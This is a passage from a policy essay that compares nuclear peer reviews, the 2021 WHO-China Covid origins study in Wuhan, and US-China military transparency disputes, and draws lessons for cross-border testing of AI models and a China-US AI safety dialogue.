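Because the reviews are secret, the public learns little from them, and mostly through the host. In July 2026 a 13-person WANO team spent two weeks at the Akademik Lomonosov, a Russian floating power plant in the Arctic. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026) reported the account of the plant's owner, the state company Rosatom, which said the team had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. The plant's director said the findings put it on a par with Russia's best.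 These claims may be true, but outsiders can't see how many problems remained or how serious they were. Fewer findings might also mean that the team was less demanding. A rival government should give such an announcement little weight, even if the review was rigorous.

The same conflict between candour and public assurance runs through disputes about whether outside testers of AI models may publish what they find.

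### Fukushima as a test

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. A tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. The waves reached about 14 metres at the plant, but its defences were designed for at most 5.7 metres. In 2008 the owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a wave of nearly 16 metres was possible, but it asked for further study instead of building new defences.

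OSART reviewers never had a direct chance to catch this, because none of the five missions Japan hosted before the accident went to Fukushima Daiichi. One went to its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, in 1992. Governments choose which plants to offer, so a country's worst site can go unreviewed for decades while the country builds a respectable record as a host.

A mission to Daiichi might well have missed the tsunami risk anyway, because reviewers assessed how well people ran the plant and largely took its design and siting, including the height of the sea wall, as given. In the earlier formula, d, the chance of finding a real problem, may have been fairly high for careless maintenance but close to zero for the tsunami risk. If so, a clean review would have provided almost no evidence about the hazard that destroyed the plant.

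Peer reviewers also depend on honest records. In 2002 the Japanese public learned that TEPCO had falsified inspection records for years at both Fukushima plants and a third site. The government's first lead came from Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected TEPCO reactors for General Electric, not from visiting reviewers.

WANO set up a commission within three weeks of the accident, according to WANO (2015), and its members voted unanimously for the commission's proposals that October. In *Safety seven years on*, Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, described 12 resulting projects. WANO had learned that it needed to help members limit the damage from an accident as well as prevent one, and it added emergency planning to its reviews. It also increased the frequency of reviews from about every six years to every four.

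Reviewers now also check whether a plant could quickly restore cooling to its used fuel and whether it properly manages the design features its safety depends on. But as of 2018, WANO did not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). A WANO team at a plant like Daiichi would therefore be more likely to ask what the staff would do in a flood, but would still leave the height of the sea wall to the owner and the regulator.

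### Do the reviews make plants safer?

The IAEA credits its missions with significant improvements in safety and cites the high share of findings that plants act on. That share is good evidence that plants take the reviews seriously, but weaker evidence that they are safer, because it includes work still under way and leaves out any problems the team missed. The people who judge progress also come from the team that made the findings, and a plant that invites a review is probably more willing than most to act on it.

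The number of findings is also a poor guide to safety. In its review of Japan's new nuclear regulator, the IAEA (2016) warned that the number of recommendations does not measure a country's safety and should not be compared between countries. A long list may reflect problems at the host or the thoroughness of the review team.

Accidents are too rare to be a good measure of whether peer review works. If the world has 440 reactors and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the chance of 20 years without a meltdown is 41%. If peer review halved the risk, that chance would rise to 64%, so 20 years without a meltdown would be only weak evidence that the reviews worked.

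The strongest evidence for peer review comes from the United States. Rees drew on more than 100 interviews to describe appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and how INPO helped change them. But in the same years American regulators became stricter, operators trained their staff better, and owners learned that a well-run reactor operates more days and earns more money. People who lived through the change can explain how INPO influenced their decisions, but they can't say what the industry would have done without it.

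### What AI companies share with plant operators

AI companies share nuclear operators' most important reason for peer review, which is that one company's disaster can hurt the others. If one company's model helped someone cause a disaster, voters and governments would probably be angry at other AI companies too. After the Fukushima accident, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, although the damaged plant was in Japan and belonged to another company, TEPCO. The parallel is imperfect, because an AI company might win customers from a disgraced competitor, whereas a German utility could gain nothing from TEPCO's meltdown.

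AI lacks other conditions that support nuclear peer review. OSART reviewers compare a plant with detailed standards that governments have negotiated over decades, while AI companies have no settled standards yet. Nuclear operators also have little technical rivalry. Shin Kori loses nothing if a Chinese visitor copies its method of handling used filters, and a plant in Spain doesn't compete with Shin Kori for customers. The people best qualified to review an AI company's safety work often build competing models. AI companies also have nothing quite like a reactor's operating licence, which lets a regulator keep inspectors on site and order a shutdown over poor maintenance.

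These differences matter less for some subjects. Reviewers could examine how a company trains its staff, handles incident reports and prepares for emergencies without seeing the weights or learning much about how it built the model. The host could time the review like the IAEA's pre-operational missions, which ideally take place three to six months before a plant first loads fuel, when managers can still fix what the team finds. But a review limited to these subjects would have the same weakness as the reviews before Fukushima. The team could find a well-run company with a good emergency plan and still not know whether its model was dangerous.

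A first peer review of an AI developer could take place outside the United States and China. Chinese and American experts served on the same team when they reviewed South Korea's Shin Kori nuclear plant. An AI developer in a third country could invite a similar team to review its safety procedures. The experts would find out whether they could agree on what counts as a problem, and neither government would have to open one of its own laboratories.

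## A visit on the host's terms: the 2021 WHO–China study in Wuhan

In early 2021, foreign scientists travelled to the Chinese city of Wuhan to study how the Covid-19 pandemic began. Reported deaths had just passed two million, and several governments already suspected China of hiding something. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had arranged the study, but no treaty gave it the right to enter Chinese hospitals, markets or laboratories. The scientists had to agree their findings with an equal number of Chinese experts, whereas an IAEA team reviewing a nuclear plant writes the findings itself and the host comments on them.

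### The terms of the invitation

In May 2020 WHO's member states, with China's support, adopted a resolution on the pandemic at the World Health Assembly. They asked WHO's Director-General to work with countries to identify the virus's "zoonotic source", meaning the animal it came from, and its route into humans. They suggested "scientific and collaborative field missions" but gave WHO no power to demand them. The request did not mention laboratory accidents.

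WHO and China then agreed on terms of reference, dated 31 July (WHO, 2020). The first phase would consist of short studies in Wuhan, such as searching hospital records, interviewing early patients and tracing the animals and food sold at the city's markets. Longer studies would follow in a second phase, in China or elsewhere. Under the terms, no hypothesis would be excluded, but the studies listed for the first phase did not include an examination of any laboratory. Laboratory workers were mentioned only as one of several groups whose stored blood might be worth testing.

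The terms were not explicit about who would carry out the first phase. Some of the work was expected to be finished before the international team started, and that team was to contribute "where needed". In practice, Chinese scientists did the studies and the visitors reviewed them, according to the joint report (WHO, 2021).

The joint team had 17 Chinese members and 17 international ones. Ten of the international members were outside experts from ten countries, and the other seven came from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health. China and WHO both had to agree on who took part. WHO sent Beijing its list of ten experts on 30 September 2020, and China replied two weeks later that it had no objection. This exchange shows no sign that China blocked anyone, but WHO knew when it drew up the list that China could.

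All members had equal status, and the team had to reach its conclusions jointly. Some members on each side had ties to institutions whose work the study would touch on. The membership list in the annexes, also published by WHO (2021), includes an official of Wuhan's Center for Disease Control (CDC), whose laboratory had moved close to the suspect Huanan market in December 2019. It also includes Peter Daszak, president of EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation that had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. WHO assessed the international members' declared interests and decided these did not compromise the study's independence.

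### Four weeks in Wuhan

The visit started late. On 5 January 2021 WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he was very disappointed that China had not finalised the team's permissions, although two members had already set out. The team reached Wuhan on 14 January and finished on 10 February. For the first two weeks its members were in quarantine and met their Chinese colleagues by video. For the next two they remained under health monitoring, so the organisers had to agree every visit and interview in advance, which ruled out unplanned stops. China quarantined other travellers too, so the rule was probably not aimed at the scientists, but it halved their time outside the hotel.

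Between 29 January and 4 February the team made nine scheduled visits. It saw two hospitals that had treated early patients, two markets, the local disease control centres, an animal health centre and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It also went to an exhibition about Covid-19 and a community centre, where residents described life under lockdown.

The authorities had closed the Huanan market on 1 January 2020 and disinfected it, so the visitors could study its layout but not the trade there. Their evidence of the virus came from samples Chinese teams had taken a year earlier. Of 923 samples from surfaces, drains and the like, 73 had tested positive, but none of the samples from animal products had. These results showed that the virus had been in the market, but not whether an animal or an infected person had brought it there.

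The team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 3 February and stayed about three and a half hours, according to reporters outside. The institute studied bat coronaviruses, and some people suspected that the virus had escaped from it. The laboratory's director showed the visitors around its highest-security section, and the virologist Shi Zhengli described her group's research on about 19,000 samples. Staff told the team that everyone there had tested negative for antibodies to the virus and that yearly external audits had found no problems. They said they had taken a database of samples offline after more than 3,000 cyberattacks. The institute's leaders also said the visit could help defuse conspiracy theories, and asked the team to support their application to become a WHO collaborating centre.

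The annexed account of that meeting records these answers but does not mention the visitors examining any audit report, blood test record or copy of the database. The answers may all have been true, but the visitors had little chance of finding a problem this way, so finding none was weak evidence that none existed. The joint report nevertheless cited good management, the absence of reported illness and negative blood tests as arguments against a laboratory accident in Wuhan.

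### Summaries and raw data

The longest dispute was over the first known patients. Chinese researchers had identified 174 people who fell ill in December 2019, 100 confirmed by laboratory tests and 74 diagnosed from symptoms. A summary of these cases gives totals, percentages and charts. The raw data would include the interview notes, the medical files and a line list, a table with one row per patient showing when the illness began, where the patient lived and worked, and what the tests found.

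The summary shows why the difference matters. According to the annex on early cases, 51 of the 174 patients had a link to the Huanan market, 113 did not, and six were unclear. These figures add up to 170, not 174. The total would be right if the first number were 55, which would also fit the 32.8% share of market-linked cases in a later WHO report. A reader with the line list could find the correct number by counting rows.

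The date of the first case is harder to check from a summary. The joint report put it at 8 December, in a patient with no known link to the market. In November 2021 Michael Worobey, a biologist at the University of Arizona, argued in *Science* that this man had seen a dentist around that date and developed Covid-19 symptoms only on 16 December. He relied on published medical details and a recorded interview. If he is right, the earliest known patient was probably a trader at the market, which would change the account of how the outbreak started. With the original interview notes, the team might have resolved the question while still in Wuhan.

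Visitors with raw data can also test the host's choices. Health institutions in Wuhan had searched 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019 and picked out 92 possible cases of Covid-19. Further tests and reviews ruled out all 92. But doctors who look mainly for severe pneumonia will miss mild cases, and the team later recommended repeating the search because the first one had relied on early definitions of the disease. With the raw records, the visitors could have tried a broader definition themselves.

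The international scientists' work plan included reviewing "raw interview data from early cases" and a line list of possible earlier ones. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said soon after the visit that the team had requested the raw data on the 174 patients but received only a summary. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, replied that the visitors had been able to see the databases in Wuhan, but that Chinese law prevented them from copying some of the data or taking it away. Both accounts could be accurate, because the team may have seen the data in Wuhan without receiving a copy to re-analyse at home.

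Marion Koopmans and ten other international members gave a milder account in the journal Nature in August 2021. They wrote that the Chinese side was reluctant to share the data because of patient confidentiality, that their mandate had not specified access to it, and that they could not overcome the legal obstacles in the time they had. They had also come to think the 174 patients were probably not the earliest, which made the records seem less urgent.

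Confidentiality is a reasonable concern even when a list has no names, since a patient's age, district, job and date of illness may be enough to identify them. But for a study published in 2022, Worobey and colleagues reconstructed some of this information from maps in the joint report, working out the approximate home locations of 155 of the patients.

### One report by host and guests

The team considered four ways the virus could have reached people and rated each on a five-point scale of opinion, from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely". The report called the scale arbitrary, and the ratings did not represent probabilities.

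| Possible route | Joint team's rating | Further work proposed |
|---|---|---|
| From one animal species to another, then to humans | Likely to very likely | Surveys of farms, animals and people in contact with them |
| Directly from the original animal host to humans | Possible to likely | Surveys of possible host species in several countries |
| Through frozen food or its packaging | Possible | Studies of frozen products and outbreaks linked to them |
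| Through a laboratory accident | Extremely unlikely | No specific study; regular reviews of high-security laboratories worldwide and follow-up of new evidence |

The team had much less evidence about the laboratory route than about the animal routes. Chinese scientists had tested more than 80,000 samples from wildlife, livestock and poultry, whereas the laboratory rating depended heavily on published research and on what laboratory staff said. The team still rated the laboratory route the least likely, though it had examined that route less directly than any other.

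In a documentary shown on Danish television in August 2021, Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international side, described how the two sides arrived at that wording. He said that the Chinese side at first did not want the report to mention a laboratory accident, and that they were still arguing two days before the mission ended. Liang then accepted a mention on condition that the report did not recommend any specific studies of the idea. Asked whether "extremely unlikely" was a Chinese demand, Ben Embarek answered that the team had chosen that category in the end, and that it did not mean impossible.

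Koopmans and colleagues wrote that the laboratory hypothesis was not part of their original terms, but that they found it too important to ignore and raised it with their Chinese counterparts. The visiting scientists widened the study's scope, and in return the host got a say in how the report dismissed the hypothesis. The report does not mention this bargain. It presents the rating as the joint assessment of 34 people and records no dissent.

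Joint authorship had advantages too. Chinese experts could correct the visitors' misunderstandings before publication, and they put their names to recommendations for more research in China. Chinese scientists later did some of that research, testing blood that donors in Wuhan had given before 2020, and reported no sign of the virus, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). A report written by the visitors alone might have had less influence on the people who held the samples.

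### The reaction and the refusal

Several of the visitors were impressed, but people who had not been there reacted very differently. Daszak said that the institute was more open than he had expected, and Thea Fischer, a Danish member, said that the trip exceeded all expectations in many ways, according to JSChina's *WHO releases report on global tracing of COVID-19 origins* (2021).

When the joint report came out on 30 March 2021, Tedros said that the team had reported difficulties in getting raw data and that its assessment of a laboratory accident had not been extensive enough. He offered to send another mission with specialists, and said in a WHO statement that "all hypotheses remain on the table". It is unusual for the head of an organisation to distance himself so quickly from a study it convened.

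The same day, 14 governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Denmark, said in a joint statement of concern that the study had been significantly delayed and had lacked access to complete, original data and samples. In May, 18 scientists complained in a letter to Science that the report had not given the two main theories balanced consideration, and President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to look into the virus's origin again.

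In July WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. According to South China Morning Post's *China reviewing WHO proposal for new study into coronavirus origins*, China's foreign ministry first said that Chinese experts were considering the proposal and that any further research needed consensus. On 22 July Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan and said it showed arrogance towards science. He objected in particular to WHO investigating a laboratory accident, because the joint team had already rated one "extremely unlikely", a phrase that the hosts and visitors had negotiated to finish the first visit.

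### China's case

Chinese officials say that they cooperated more than other governments would have. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Liang told diplomats from 29 European countries and the European Union that China had invited WHO's experts while still under pressure to control the epidemic at home. China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study* (2021) reproduced the government's official account of its cooperation. The amount of work done supports part of the officials' claim. Staff at 233 health institutions searched records for the study, and Chinese researchers ran further analyses during the visit at the visitors' request.

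Chinese officials also say that they shared what Chinese law allowed and that foreign politicians treated China as a suspect. Senior American officials had been promoting the laboratory theory since the spring of 2020, well before the team arrived. A government in that position may well see a request for laboratory records as an attempt to build a case against it. China also argued that the search should move to other countries, and the joint report recommended some studies outside China.

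Patient privacy could explain why interview notes could not leave Wuhan, but not why WHO was not given details of the animals on sale or of laboratory safety procedures. Secrecy and worry about blame could explain those gaps even if China was not responsible for the origin of the virus, just as Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety helped explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors.

### What was still missing in 2025 and 2026

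After China refused, WHO handed the question to a new group of independent experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). When WHO named the members, South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* reported that it was uncertain whether the group would ever travel to China.

SAGO's June 2025 assessment found that most of the available scientific evidence supported an animal origin, but SAGO could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident without more information. WHO (2025) said that China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. WHO had also not received everything it requested from Germany and the United States, whose governments had produced their own reports, and SAGO had no raw data from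 any source.

SAGO's Chinese member, Yang Yungui, who had led the Chinese group on virus genetics in the 2021 study, asked not to be listed as an author of SAGO's 2025 assessment. The Russian and Cambodian members did the same, and a fourth person resigned. The others could then publish without finding wording that everyone would accept. Four of the international scientists from the 2021 team signed the assessment, which no longer called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. The change suggests that the 2021 rating claimed more than the team could know. It does not prove that they had compromised in Wuhan, because by 2025 they had four more years of research to draw on and a mandate that covered laboratory safety.

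In February 2026, 23 of SAGO's 27 original members restated their position in *COVID's origins* (2026), a comment in Nature. Two months later WHO proposed 24 members for a second term running to 2028, according to its *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026). Meanwhile, the political argument has hardened. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of the pandemic. China replied in an official paper in April 2025, suggesting that the virus might have appeared in the United States first. Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate, accuses Fauci of pushing "preferred narrative"* (2026) reports that the White House reopened the dispute in July 2026 by accusing Anthony Fauci, a former presidential medical adviser, of promoting a natural origin as a "preferred narrative".

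### Whether the visit raised suspicion

The visit seems to have reassured some participants but made many of the governments that read its findings more suspicious. Their suspicion had other causes too, since relations between Washington and Beijing were already poor and nobody had found an infected animal that could explain the outbreak. Some governments might have been just as suspicious if China had refused the visit. But the 14 governments criticised the delay and the lack of original data, so at least part of their distrust came from the terms of the study.

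China's control of the data probably did the most damage. The visiting experts spent two weeks in quarantine, but they could have used that time to analyse a line list if they had had one. China's say over the team's membership mattered less in practice, as far as the documents show, although it gave critics another reason to doubt the team's independence. No later concession could undo the harm done by the delay, because the market had been empty for a year by the time the team arrived.

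The joint rating comes second. Without it, the guests could have reported that they had heard the institute's answers but could not check them. That would have embarrassed the host a little in February 2021, but it would also have given Tedros less to disown in March and Chinese officials less to quote in July. In the British and Norwegian warhead exercise, the inspectors wrote their own report and the hosts added their observations. The same arrangement in Wuhan would have let readers see where the two sides disagreed.

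Both problems could recur if a company invited a rival country's experts to test an AI model. The equivalent of the line list would be a record of every question, the model's full answer and its score. Guests given only an average score could not tell whether a few answers were alarming or whether the scoring was too lenient. The host could let them study the full record on its premises and check the totals before they left. The two sides could also agree beforehand that guests would not rate anything they had been unable to test.

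## Reciprocity and Chinese views of military transparency

After the Wuhan study, Chinese officials thought they had shown their guests a great deal, but many Western governments thought the guests had seen far too little. American and Chinese officers have had a similar argument about their armed forces for decades. They disagree about whether disclosure creates trust or trust must come first, and about what one side should fairly give in return for the other's disclosure.

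### Trust first

Lu (2012), in *Military Transparency involving China and the United States*, gave an unusually full account of the Chinese position. Lu, an officer at China's National Defense University, distinguished openness about strategic intentions from openness about military capabilities. Lu argued that intentions matter more and are easier to disclose, since every country keeps some capabilities secret. Chinese officials had already taken this position. One statement from October 2009 called openness about strategic intentions "the most basic and important" kind, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*.

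After its first nuclear test in 1964, China declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. In *Strategic Transparency*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, Teng (2012) argued that this pledge made the number and location of China's bombs unimportant, and that revealing a minimal arsenal would ruin it as a deterrent.

Teng argued more broadly that openness does greater harm to weaker countries. If knowing where every missile was let an attacker destroy nine in ten, a country with 20 missiles would have two left, while a country with 1,000 would still have 100. The same disclosure would deprive the smaller country of most of its deterrent and the larger one of very little. Teng illustrated the value of secrecy with a story from a classic Chinese novel, in which a commander saves an empty fortress by making the enemy suspect a trap, a trick that works only if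 nobody can look inside.

Lu also argued that trust has to come before disclosure. In Europe, governments negotiated confidence-building measures before they opened their armies to each other. This is weak evidence for Lu's claim, because governments may negotiate when they distrust each other, and Lu conceded that the European arrangements had helped to prevent accidental conflict while trust was lacking. Lu was more persuasive in writing that China shows another country more as political relations improve. Lu added that Chinese hosts like to show guests their better side as a matter of hospitality, though American visitors would probably consider such a tour staged.

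### Disclosure first

American officials take the opposite view. Richard Lawless, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2007 that without a proper explanation of China's growing forces, the United States was left "having to assume the most dangerous intent a capability offers" (Kan 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*). On this view, secrecy also hurts China, because its neighbours may arm themselves against the worst case, and in a crisis Washington might mistake a defensive alert for preparations to attack, according to Hudson Institute's *Hagel's Visit Highlights Greater Chinese Military Transparency*.

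The American argument is strongest on intentions, because a government that planned to use nuclear weapons first could still pledge not to. But the United States also gains from openness in a way a weaker country would not, because, as Teng noted, a strong country deters its rivals by letting them see its weapons.

*Assessing Chinese Military Transparency* (Kiselycznyk and Saunders, 2010) tried to make the argument less subjective by scoring defence white papers, in which governments explain their military policies, on 19 topics. The scores measure how much a government wrote, not whether it was true. China's six papers from 1998 to 2008 became only modestly more open. The last was about as informative as those of India and most South-East Asian countries, but much less informative than those of Japan and South Korea.

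### What American guests saw

In October 2005 US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld visited the headquarters of the Second Artillery, the force that ran China's nuclear missiles. His hosts said that no foreigner had entered it in its 39-year history, according to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal. The commander repeated China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and an officer gave a slide presentation on organisation and training. The presentation covered new versions of a long-range missile, as The Washington Times (2005) reported, but not the number of missiles China had. The hosts refused Rumsfeld's request to see the national command centre, as they had refused an earlier defence secretary in 1998.

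In keeping with Chinese doctrine, the guests heard a statement of intentions but got nothing they could count. The visit did not change Rumsfeld's public message. On the same day, he said that China was arousing suspicion by understating its military spending.

Admiral Mike Mullen, the highest-ranking US officer, saw more hardware in July 2011. His staff understood that he was the first Western military leader to view a CSS-7, a short-range ballistic missile, on its mobile launcher (Parrish, 2011, *Mullen Cites Importance of U.S.-China Relationship*). He also watched an anti-terrorism drill and visited an air base and a submarine base (Beijing Review, 2011). Mullen had asked to see a particular type of submarine, and a Chinese official predicted that he would be satisfied (China Daily, 2011). Naming the type gave Mullen a little control over what he would see, although his hosts could still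 choose which submarine of that type to show him.

Mullen's tour returned a visit that his counterpart, General Chen Bingde, had made in May. Chen had toured American bases, including the Army's National Training Center in California, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *PLA Delegation Visit to U.S. May 2011 Backgrounder*. The Pentagon had refused to let Chinese officers observe an exercise there in 1999, partly because it doubted that China would offer similar access. DVIDS's *Mullen* reported that Chen called the exchange of visits within little more than a month unprecedented. The goodwill lasted until September, when President Obama approved new arms sales to Taiwan and China postponed two joint exercises and a visit by the US commander in the Pacific.

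In April 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel went aboard the Liaoning, China's first aircraft carrier, at Qingdao. Kan lists this among the occasions when American officials were the first foreigners to get such access. The Liaoning was a refitted Soviet ship, and the US Navy had operated carriers for some 90 years, so the visit probably revealed few secrets that mattered to the Americans. Washington was more interested in having China explain its doctrine for cyber operations. Shortly before the trip, American officials had briefed Chinese officers on the Pentagon's own cyber doctrine in the hope of a similar briefing in return, but they had not received one.

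### The 1999 law

The United States has also set legal limits on military openness. In the 1990s it gave Chinese officers broad access to American warships, exercises and even military manuals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China*. Congress grew alarmed, especially after allegations that China had obtained American nuclear weapons technology through espionage, and restricted such access in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999).

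Section 1201 barred the defence secretary from authorising any contact with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, that would "create a national security risk due to an inappropriate exposure" to 12 subjects. These included nuclear operations, advanced logistics, surveillance, military space operations, classified information and access to Defense Department laboratories. The section exempted search and rescue and humanitarian work.

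The word "inappropriate" allows considerable discretion, since an exchange on a listed subject is lawful if the secretary judges that it creates no security risk. In January 2010 the US commander in the Pacific told Congress that no current exchange came close to the limit.

Chinese officers count the law among the main obstacles to military relations, along with arms sales to Taiwan and American reconnaissance near China. In *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military*, Zhou (2015), a fellow of a PLA research academy, objected mostly to the discretion American officials have in applying it. According to Zhou, they stress their freedom to make exceptions when they want to learn about China's nuclear, space or cyber forces, and cite the law when China asks about something they would rather hide. Zhou noted that Chinese officers can also cite the law, reminding the Americans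 that it makes such discussions "inappropriate". Zhou also argued that the law had failed to slow the PLA, which could build its own weapons and train with Russia.

The complaint about selective use seems fair, but China has also refused requests without publishing any list, as in 1998, when it would not let the head of the US Air Force fly in one of its Su-27 fighters. With a written list, guests at least know beforehand what is likely to be closed.

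The law covers the defence secretary's dealings with the PLA, so it would not by itself stop an American AI company from inviting civilian researchers from China, although export controls might.

### The RIMPAC exercises

RIMPAC, a naval exercise that the United States leads off Hawaii every two years, tested these limits in practice. China sent four ships in 2014, and the US Navy invited them to join in gunnery, counter-piracy, disaster relief and medicine, search and rescue, and diving and salvage. The US Navy refused a Chinese request to practise boarding a hostile ship from a helicopter. China also stationed an intelligence-gathering ship outside Hawaii's territorial waters during the exercise. This was legal, and American ships collected intelligence near China in the same way, but it annoyed members of Congress who had opposed the invitation.

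China took part in RIMPAC again in 2016. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew its invitation to that summer's exercise, citing China's militarisation of disputed islands in the South China Sea. The decision had little to do with Chinese sailors' conduct at RIMPAC. Representative Randy Forbes had objected in 2014 that inviting China would reward it for belligerence towards its neighbours, and by 2018 the Pentagon was also treating the invitation as a reward.

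### Why visits are hard to match

The two sides could measure a fair return in several ways, and all of them can mislead.

| Measure | Fair exchange | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One visit for one visit | A parade ground counts as much as a command centre |
| Rank | A general for a general | Specialists may learn more than their commanders |
| Type of site | A carrier for a carrier | Similar sites may hold very different secrets |
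| Information | Each side learns equally much | Neither side can check what the other learned |

The available counts of visits are inconclusive. The Pentagon complained in 2003 that China had shown American delegations only "showcase" units. A 2004 study by RAND, an American research organisation, found that this appeared to be inaccurate, according to Kan. Americans had visited 51 Chinese units between 1993 and 1999, while Chinese delegations had visited 71 American units between 1994 and 1999. RAND recommended that the Pentagon stop treating reciprocity as an issue and concentrate on better planning and educational exchanges. Educational exchanges were also uneven, since China taught foreign officers separately from its own until 2009, while American military colleges tended to mix them.

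Equal numbers of visits would not give both sides equal information. In information theory, a visit that settles a yes-or-no question gives guests one bit if they thought both answers equally likely, but only 0.29 bits on average if they were already 95% sure of the answer. The United States publishes so much about its forces that Chinese guests often know the answer before they arrive, while American guests in China more often don't. The more secretive host therefore tends to reveal more per visit, which gives China another reason to resist equal numbers.

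Skills flow the other way, because a less experienced navy can learn a lot from watching a more experienced one. China acknowledged in its 2013 defence white paper that exercises with foreign forces helped it modernise faster. Each side can therefore sincerely believe that the other benefits more.

### The first thing to go in a crisis

China and the United States both cancel military visits in protest because doing so is quick and visible and does not weaken either side's forces. The United States suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and restricted them after a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane in 2001. China cancelled or postponed contacts in 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2011 over arms sales to Taiwan.

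China cancelled talks between senior commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The safety meetings exist to prevent collisions, which become more dangerous when relations are bad. Chinese doctrine partly explains the decision, because if openness depends on trust, it should shrink when trust does. American officials saw the decision as a loss of contact when they needed it most.

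US-China military contacts were slow to recover. In June 2023, *US defense secretary calls China's refusal to meet unfortunate* (Yamaguchi, 2023) reported that China had declined a meeting between the two defence chiefs. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that November to restore military contacts, and the defence chiefs spoke the following April (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). By November 2024, China's minister was again refusing to meet (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

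Contacts were more frequent in late 2026. On 2–3 November, officials met in Washington to discuss crisis communications, including additional channels and faster ways to make contact, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A Chinese spokesman confirmed the meeting but not reports that the US defence secretary might soon visit China, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). The two militaries then met in Shanghai on 18–20 November, reviewed the past year's encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). An AI exchange that depended on the same political relations could end just as suddenly.

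### Does the weaker-side argument still hold?

If weakness explains Chinese secrecy, China should have become more open as it grew stronger, but this has happened only in part. The Strategist's *PLA tries its hand at transparency* suggested that China was beginning to gain from displaying its power. In September 2025 China paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time, though a parade shows only what the host selects. China still publishes no total for its nuclear warheads, which the Pentagon puts at more than 600, and after 2019 it went at least six years without a new edition of its general defence white paper. Lu's claim that openness follows political relations fits this record better, since relations with Washington were mostly poor in those years.

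The two countries have partly swapped roles in AI. Chinese developers publish the weights of their leading models, while the strongest American models are closed. The performance gap has also narrowed. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Benchmark scores can understate the gap, however. If an American model answers 97% of questions correctly and a Chinese model's score is 3% lower, the Chinese model makes about twice as many mistakes. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

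The weaker-side argument does not explain open weights well, because downloading a model leaves the original intact, whereas an enemy that finds a missile can destroy it. A company that is slightly behind may even benefit from publishing its weights, because it can attract users from competitors who charge for access.

The argument is stronger for hardware. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so a Chinese company that opened its data centre to American visitors might reveal that it is short of chips or that it has restricted ones. An American company would risk less by hosting a similar tour.

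A simple swap of model tests would instead favor China. Chinese experts who tested a closed American model would learn things they could not learn at home, while Americans who tested a Chinese model with published weights in Beijing would gain little, since they can download it at home. Publishing weights also does the reverse of what Chinese military doctrine recommends, which is to reveal intentions but not capabilities.

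### What Chinese experts proposed for AI in 2026

Around the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, several Chinese scholars suggested what the new China-US AI dialogue should cover. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred to focus on narrow areas where both countries clearly faced the same risk. Xiao's examples included technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, and talks to agree on terminology.

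In September Xiao also proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to exchange experience as models changed. Xiao suggested meeting online or in third countries, because Chinese and American researchers had fewer chances to meet and needed to be able to disagree without harming their careers or their employers. Meeting in a third country would also avoid the question of which side visits first.

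Cai Cuihong of Fudan University put reciprocity first. Cai wanted China and the United States to share incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming experience, but warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States had designed alone. An equal number of visits would probably not satisfy this condition if the United States alone set the standards for passing.

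Both sides have softened their positions in the old dispute about trust. Xiao asked only for a minimum of mutual confidence and suggested that governments could help by not imposing new sanctions just before a meeting. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, the American analyst Sheehan (2026) called trust between the two powers unrealistic and unnecessary. Sheehan valued technical talks because experts can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if they can't tell what it will do. Sheehan also rejected any bargain in which China offered more safety work in return for looser chip controls.

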